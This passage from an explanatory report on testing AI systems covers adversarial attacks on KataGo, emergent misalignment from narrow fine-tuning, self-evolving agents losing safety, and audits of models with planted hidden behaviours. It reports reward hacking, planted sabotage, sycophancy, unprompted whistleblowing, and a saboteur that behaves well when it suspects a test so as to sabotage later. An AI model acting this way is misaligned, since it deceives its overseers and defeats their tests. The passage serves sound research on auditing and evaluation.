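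Each version of KataGo faced a different attacker, so the rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't show that retraining made it easier to beat. But the new attackers' success shows that the old attacker's defeats were weak evidence of how well a retrained version would resist a new attack. By the rule of three, no wins in 50 games put the old attacker's win rate below about 6 per cent, but that bound doesn't apply to an attacker that has adapted to the repair.

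Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks by automating the cycle. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. At 256 visits, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it trained with. The ninth attacker still won 59 per cent of games against the ninth version at 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent at 65,536.

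A separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, used only 5 per cent as much computing power as the defence. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the training had given KataGo some protection. The training had also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, and the original 2022 program won 66 per cent of them against the ninth version. A developer who retested only the attacks would have missed this loss.

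All the attackers from the nine rounds used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences matter little to people, because an amateur who understands why the ring is in danger can capture the stones inside it before the attacker captures the ring. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular forms of the attack without learning this general defence. Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of neural network caused the weakness by training a Go program that used a different type, a vision transformer. A cyclic attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, although the attacker had trained for longer than its opponent.

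*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a system that corrects errors in quantum computers. An attacking program made the system fail in 91.2 per cent of attempts. Retraining the system cut that program's success rate to 16.2 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. A new attacking program, trained against the updated system, then found a different weak point.

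### Narrow training with broad effects

The Go researchers knew which behaviour the retraining was supposed to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered that training a language model on one task could change its behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned models (gave already trained models a further, shorter round of training) on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

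The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues trained two other sets of models for comparison. One set saw the same requests with secure answers. The other saw the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set became broadly malicious on the questions they were asked, so neither extra training on code nor the flaws in the code could explain the effect by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depended on what the answers implied about the assistant's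 intentions, since insecure code looks malicious when the flaw is hidden from the user but not when the user requested it for a security class.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When they asked for quick ways to earn money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice didn't become misaligned.

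Later researchers found very different rates. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), models trained on bad data gave misaligned answers between 16.67 and 35 per cent of the time, while models trained on good data rarely gave any. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat into the bad data and trained six models, of which only one showed a significant effect, at 18 per cent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and that they can include a loss of ability wrongly counted as a change in behaviour. The rates are good evidence that the effect occurs in some models, but a developer can't use them to predict how likely it is in another.

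Several obvious checks would have missed it. A test of the model's programming would have found insecure code but given no reason to check its medical advice. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, nearly all their models reached the maximum reward, so the training would have looked successful in the records.

Even a standard safety test may not clearly detect misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested models that had become misaligned with StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of the change. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to harmful requests stayed much the same.

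### Repairs that spread and repairs that hide the fault

Further training on a narrow task can also reduce misalignment far beyond the training examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training another copy on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, even though health advice had nothing to do with the original fault.

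After 180 steps of repair, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original level on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples may mainly suppress the broad effect while leaving more of the narrow habit in place.

Rao and colleagues found that a quick repair can look more durable than it is. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round did make the model misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had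 come from the difference in length. The study tested only one model and doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but a tester who wants to know whether a repair will last should check for such superficial differences in the data.

Dubiński and colleagues tested repairs differently, by adding some feature of the bad training data to unrelated questions. They told models trained on insecure code to write their answers inside a Python template, and told models trained on code written for teaching that the answer was for a class. They also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, then asked questions about the sea.

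| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
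| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

A developer who used only the standard questions would have passed every one of these models. The results also change the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' comparison models. The models trained on code for teaching had appeared harmless, but the GPT-4.1 version gave misaligned answers when a cue made the question resemble its training. The GPT-4o version did so only 0.3 per cent of the time. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the cue, so the cue alone doesn't explain the misalignment.

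Mixing in ordinary chat mostly hid the problem, whereas training on 10,000 ordinary examples afterwards removed nearly all of it. The remaining rate of 0.41 per cent is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, which is too few to measure the rate precisely, but the original model gave none.

Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested it by training GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Models trained without the method called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of tests. Most models trained with it rarely or never did so when given no instruction, but nearly always did when given the training instruction. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, which told them never to adopt an unexpected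 character.

A repair may also fail after more training on the same bad data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts two methods that act on a model's internal representations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had added a penalty to discourage representations linked to misalignment, but training bypassed it during a second pass through the data. A stricter method, which removes the relevant part of the representation, still worked after a second pass. This is better evidence that a repair lasts than a test straight after the repair, though a system that learns continually would go through far more than two passes.

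### Agents that change as they work

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or visiting websites. Some agents learn from this work without a developer deciding on each change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for cases in which this learning produces harmful behaviour. It identifies four parts of an agent that can change:

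- the parameters of its language model
- its memory of earlier tasks
- the tools that it writes or collects
- its workflow, meaning the order and division of its work

These parts need different tests. For tools, the researchers checked whether agents created and reused risky ones, and whether they rejected malicious tools from the internet that looked useful. A developer who tests only the language model will miss changes in the agent's memory or tools.

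*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) follows changes in agents' memory over time. The agents worked in a simulated household and stored their experience of the tasks. After every 20 steps of learning, the researchers retested the agents by trying to make them behave harmfully. The success rate of these attempts rose sharply early on and then stayed high, and no agent returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

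All the stored experience came from harmless tasks, so checking the memory for dangerous instructions would have found none. The household tasks wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the change appeared only when the researchers gave the agents harmful requests. The experiment shows that harmless experience isn't always safe to learn from, though it doesn't establish that every agent with a memory becomes less safe.

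A possible cause is that memories useful for finishing tasks displace memories about safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent may overwrite safety memories or become less likely to retrieve them as other memories accumulate. If the agent deletes its only record of a restriction, it can't recover it unless someone supplies it again. A tester could look for this by giving the agent a restriction early on and checking at intervals whether it still obeys.

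Memory can also make behaviour safer. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how EchoSafe stores reflections on earlier cases and uses them to adjust its safety decisions to the situation. The survey treats this as evidence that memory can improve safety, but not as a guarantee for other agents, because EchoSafe works with images as well as text. It also notes that each existing benchmark measures only part of how an agent changes. One tests whether an agent can recognise a risk, while another tests what happens when its tools expose it to hostile content. An agent might recognise a risk as well as before but have become more likely to take it.

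### How often and where to retest

The household agents changed early, so a developer who tested them only at the end of a long run would have found the problem much too late. One early test wouldn't have been enough either, because their safety kept declining in the longer runs. It makes sense to test often just after learning begins, or after a change in what the system learns from, and then to continue at longer intervals. One experiment used an interval of twenty steps, but that number has no special significance for other systems.

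Measurements inside a model might help show when an extra test is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature they called the "toxic persona", which was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity rose substantially even when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad and the models gave no misaligned answers on the 44 questions. However, Rao and colleagues found that another proposed internal sign, a sudden turn in the direction of the parameter changes, didn't consistently match changes in behaviour. A rise in such a measure is therefore a good reason to run more tests, but the absence of a rise doesn't justify skipping them.

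The training data can suggest what to test. If a system was trained on code, a tester can put ordinary questions into a code template, as Dubiński and colleagues did, and compare the answers with those given to the same questions without the template. This works best when the tester knows what was in the data, and it is less useful for an agent that has collected its own experience for months. It also helps to run the same questions on a copy trained for as long on harmless data. Several training runs may be necessary, because the same procedure can give different results. Inoculation prompting, for example, suppressed the Hitler answers in nine of ten runs and failed in the other.

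A repaired system needs a new search for failures as well as a retest of the old ones. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, so a developer could hardly repeat such a search after every small update. Continuing to train an existing attacker takes less computing power and quickly shows whether a variation of the old attack still works. But Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by restarting an attacker from an early stage of training, before it had learned the cyclic attack. At least some searches should therefore start afresh, or they may find only new versions of known failures.

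## Experiments with language models that have known hidden behaviours

The attackers that beat KataGo found several weaknesses, but nobody knows how many they missed. Researchers can count misses by deliberately training a fault, called a planted behaviour, into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Experimenters did much the same with human testers when they added defects to the text editor jEdit. A planted behaviour is usually harder to identify than a broken editor command, because it is a tendency that may appear in only some conversations.

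### From human teams to auditor agents

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work as intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This shows that such an audit can succeed, but four attempts on one model can't show how often. The auditors' access to the model also matters. *AuditBench* cites another 2025 audit in which auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

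A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer, but an auditor agent (an AI system that designs and runs tests on another AI system) can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model from the 2025 audit, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this model while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate how well it would do on other models.

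Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, but people still had to read many transcripts to identify them.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of test cases, consisting of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 different planted behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

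Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in their training. Two learned it from 3,000 sample conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. One method used only answers that hid the behaviour. A stronger method also used answers that revealed it, as examples of what to avoid.

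The auditor agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was testing and set that model's instructions. In most experiments it also had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each tested model with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

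| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's next message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three methods, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

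An attempt counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, so the measure penalises missed behaviours but not false alarms.

The success rates also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool, which had models continue plain text from many different openings, succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58 per cent, which implies about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. A developer who doesn't know how a fault arose can't tell which of these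 figures applies.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 points worse than ordinary chat.

### Finding evidence and using it

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it. One was that agents often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it. The helper model closed much of this gap by producing the varied inputs itself.

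Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these attempts they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

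The third difficulty was turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Repeating an audit doesn't fully solve this. In one group of models, an agent using ordinary chat found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. At that rate, it would need 47 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and would make 470 guesses in total. In an experiment, someone who knows the answer picks out the correct guess, but the auditor of a real model would have to investigate them all.

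### Petri and Bloom

Petri, described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), is a tool for exploratory testing. A researcher starts with a question, such as whether a model will deceive someone when its goals conflict, and writes a short instruction that sets out a scenario. An auditor agent plays the user and simulates any tools the model tries to use. It chooses each message based on what the model has done and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge, also a language model, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, including deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revises the instructions.

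Anthropic used Petri to study models that reported their simulated employers' wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Exploratory reading of transcripts led the researchers to suspect four influences, which they then tested in controlled comparisons by varying each separately. Models were much more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Some even reported activities that the documents described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

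Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues introduced in *Bloom* (2025), measures a behaviour that the researcher names in advance. It works in four stages:

- An agent reads a description of the behaviour, with any examples, and writes an account of what to look for.
- It invents scenarios intended to bring the behaviour out.
- An agent runs each scenario, playing the user and the tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
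- A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Like the raw crash rate in hostile traffic, it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. It is more useful for comparing models tested with the same settings.

Researchers can use Bloom for confirmatory testing if they fix those settings and a pass mark beforehand. Even then, its agent adapts to the model within a conversation, and a second run may use different scenarios. Gupta and colleagues recommend finding behaviours with Petri and then measuring them with Bloom.

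One test of Bloom used ten behaviours planted by giving ordinary models special instructions. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so there was no difference to find. Scores also depended on which agent did the testing, so a low score can come from a weak tester. For a model that became increasingly excited during a conversation, most agents produced a gap of about six points between the altered and ordinary versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of about one.

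### What the auditor knows beforehand

In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested whether extra material makes a Petri auditor more effective (*Audit tools of the trade*). The models under test worked as programming assistants. Some auditors received a real codebase as inspiration, and others received transcripts of the same model on a related benchmark. The table gives the average reward-hacking scores on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, each based on about 20 audits.

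| Auditor | Model under test | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Giving the auditor the codebase lowered the score in both pairs where the score had room to fall, and giving it the transcripts raised the score in all four. The auditors with transcripts had also received the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the increase remained. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the auditor learning from the abstract what kind of task brings out reward hacking, rather than learning the model's habits from the transcripts.

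The transcripts had no such effect when Slater and colleagues used another team's instructions for the same behaviour. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied, obeying harmful requests and giving in to a user who wants a bad change to the code. The study therefore doesn't show which material is best, but a paragraph of background can move a score from near the bottom of the scale to the middle. A developer comparing two versions of a model needs to give the auditor exactly the same material both times.

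### An audit that included harmless models

An audit should also include models without the fault, because an auditor who suspects every model will catch all the bad ones. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results.

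He identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the harmless models. Catching three saboteurs out of three is still weak evidence that the method is reliable, because a method that caught only 37 per cent of such models would catch all three about one time in twenty.

Petri's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The judge had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. Even the harmless versions misbehaved more than the Claude model publicly available at the time. If they had behaved as well as that model, the averages would have revealed all three saboteurs.

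### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse, as emergent misalignment can be. The saboteurs were even easier to find, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

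Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess their planted behaviours, whereas a model with a natural fault might describe it when asked. The scoring can also count a real discovery as a failure. Llama already had faults before any were planted, and an agent that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour got no credit.

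A success rate on planted faults is therefore a poor estimate of how many natural faults an audit will catch. It is better evidence about which tools work, provided that a tool that does best on some models still outperforms the others on models trained differently. The best AuditBench tools mostly did not do this on the hardest group of models.

### Errors of automated judges

The judge in AuditBench only has to compare ten guesses with a known answer. Judges in Petri and Bloom have to decide whether a conversation shows deception or sabotage, which people may disagree about. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the human put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores with 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

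A judge can rank transcripts correctly and still produce the wrong elicitation rate. If it scored every transcript two points too high, the correlation would still be 1, but every 5 would become a 7 and count towards the rate. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by checking low, middle and high scores separately, and found the best agreement for low and high scores. They had also refined their instructions by studying mistakes made by these Claude models, which probably favoured the models in the comparison.

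Some of a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. When five models judged the same Petri transcripts, GPT-5 gave lower misalignment scores to three OpenAI models, itself included, than the other judges did. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and scored worrying transcripts too low. Judges also sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned even though their instructions excluded it, apparently because it contained something else worth reporting. Adding categories such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes reduced this problem.

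Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judge models from companies that had no other models in the study. The judges' agreement was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but can't remove a mistake that all three share, and the study had no human scores that could reveal such a mistake. A researcher can look for shared mistakes by reading a random sample of transcripts as well as the high-scoring ones, since a fault the judges missed will have a low score.

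### Models that recognise a test

The most informative scenarios for testing a model may also be the least like ordinary use. A model that recognises an extreme scenario as a test may behave differently than it would in real use. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. The study showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more like a test than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the same company's older ones.

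These scores also depend on the method. A set of questions that works well for one model can give another a score that is up to 0.08 too low. Real conversations also looked more like real use to every judge when a Claude model had written the assistant's side. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so researchers also count how often models raise the suspicion unprompted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 report from OpenAI, found such remarks in 1.2 per cent of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8 per cent from another, compared with 0.018 per cent of real traffic. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, the rate on hazardous tasks was 19 per cent when the model gave a single answer and 6 per cent when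 it acted step by step. Most of those cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Such counts miss any suspicion a model doesn't put into words. For instance, according to the instructions reproduced in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Petri's judge gives the top score for awareness only when a model explicitly says it is in a test and explains how it knows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares remarks in tests with remarks in real use, and warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware.

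Awareness seems to affect behaviour in some cases. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where it voiced suspicion and 39 per cent of the others. If a model with those rates voiced suspicion in a fifth of its tests, it would act unsafely in 36 per cent of them overall, three points below its rate when it voiced none. Unspoken suspicion could make the tests understate its unsuspecting rate by more. The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the difference, because the suspicious episodes may have involved more obvious dangers. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which changing the internal activity linked to awareness also changed safety-related behaviour.

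Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. In one *SayDo* episode, a model wrote that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but decided that it was probably meant to pour a liquid, and poured it. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs reasoned that obeying the rules in a possible test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, and then refused an unauthorised request. The auditor could see its reasoning, but someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

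### Making tests more realistic

Some signs that a model is being tested are easy to remove. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated messages carried dates that had already passed when the model was trained, and that its simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real ones. Other signs are part of the scenario itself, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals given to the model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the simulated environment. A task that also occurs in real use should raise the same suspicion there, so the test result may still apply.

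Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried two ways to reduce models' stated awareness of being tested. A second model checked each of the auditor's moves and sent implausible ones back for rewriting, and researchers added concrete detail to the scenario instructions. Together, these changes reduced stated awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. The checker alone reduced it by 37.2 per cent, and the revised instructions alone by 21.7 per cent.

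Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the revised tests. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more routine material, so the lower scores were not clear evidence of better behaviour. Slater and colleagues' codebase result is ambiguous for a similar reason. In the two pairs where reward hacking fell, the judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic. The models may have behaved better in a more believable setting, or the auditor may have become less inventive.

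The OpenAI report instead simulated ordinary use, and all three of its measures of awareness were then within 2.6 times their level in real traffic. Li and colleagues describe one way to build such a simulation, in which the tester takes a real conversation, removes the assistant's last reply and has another model write a new one. But simulated ordinary use, like any random sample, contains few hard contexts. To get more, the tester has to select or invent hard conversations, and the invented ones may again look like tests.

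## Evidence from deployed systems and incident reports

Ordinary use eventually exposes deployed systems to hard conditions, including some that no tester would have thought of. When something goes wrong, the developer or an outside investigator may publish a report, and readers can compare what happened with what the developer had tested.

An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and advertised as learning from its conversations. Within a day, a group of users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under many conditions, but had overlooked this kind of attack. Microsoft also had long experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by about 40 million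 people in China, but that experience did not show how a different chatbot would fare with people who were trying to make it misbehave and could copy whatever worked.

### A driverless car that misread a collision

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. The car faced an unusual sequence of events, not an attack. Cruise (2024), a subsidiary of General Motors, published two investigations it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws safety lessons that the two firms had not been asked to provide. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the car hit her.

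| Time | What happened | What the car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crossed the car's lane against the signal | Predicted that she would be clear in time and kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hit her at 21.7 mph | Had predicted both their paths, but not that they might collide |
| −0.78 | She landed in the car's lane, about 21 feet ahead | Was tracking her only intermittently and did not brake |
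| −0.25 | The car was travelling at 19.1 mph | Detected an obstacle and began to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph | Recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath | Looked for a place to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moved off, reaching 7.7 mph | Carried out the pull-over |
| 5.8 | A wheel had been slipping against her body | Registered a fault in the car's movement and began to stop |
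| 8.8 | The car came to rest | |

The software's response depended on where it located the impact. A frontal collision with a person should have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was out to one side. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

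Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The pull-over rule would probably have passed a confirmatory test, because pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts. The rule caused harm only in combination with a blind spot, a wrong inference about the impact and an error in the map.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it. Koopman points out that, by Exponent's own figures, the car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, and that it had already detected her stranded in front of the other vehicle. They are applying different standards, since no human reacts instantly. Both agree that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have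 checked before making the second movement.

Neither investigation set out to assess how Cruise had tested its cars. Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to engineers, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its scope. The nearest thing to evidence is Koopman's quotations from Cruise staff, who called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact and described the scenario as an "insane hypothetical".

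A tester could have designed a test for this failure without foreseeing the full sequence, which would indeed have been hard to foresee. She could have tested what the car does after any collision that leaves a person on the ground, varying the person's position. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect in similarly general terms in its recall notice for 950 vehicles, saying that the car might try to move to the side of the road after a crash when it shouldn't. Such a test might still have missed the failure if the simulator had a perfect map or gave the sensors a clear view under the bumper.

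### What five million miles could measure

Cruise's record is useful because the company published its mileage. According to Quinn Emanuel, this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. After the crash, Cruise estimated in recall papers published by NHTSA that its collision-detection system could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

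Five million miles of driving had a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one such collision if the lower figure is right, and a 5 per cent chance if the higher figure is right. Cruise would have needed between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Its clean record before October 2023 was therefore weak evidence that the car would behave safely after a collision. A test that began at the moment of impact could have examined that behaviour without that driving.

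Cruise's five million miles put only wide limits on its injury and death rates, and its cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. One injury in that distance is consistent with a true rate between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. There had been no deaths, since the pedestrian survived the most severe crash in Cruise's history. By the rule of three, the death rate was therefore below 60 per 100 million miles, but that upper limit is about 55 times the rate for American drivers in the RAND calculation.

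A longer record would narrow these ranges, but if the software changed in the meantime, they would describe an average over many versions. The count also depends on what the developer includes. NHTSA had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two more of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. An encroachment in which nobody is hurt doesn't appear in an injury rate, though it may reflect the same weakness.

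### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The Cruise reports show little about what testers thought beforehand. There is much more evidence of this for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One user tested it by proposing, as a joke, a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea had potential.

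OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each update, engineers trained the model on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings came from several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. They tested many small changes separately before combining them.

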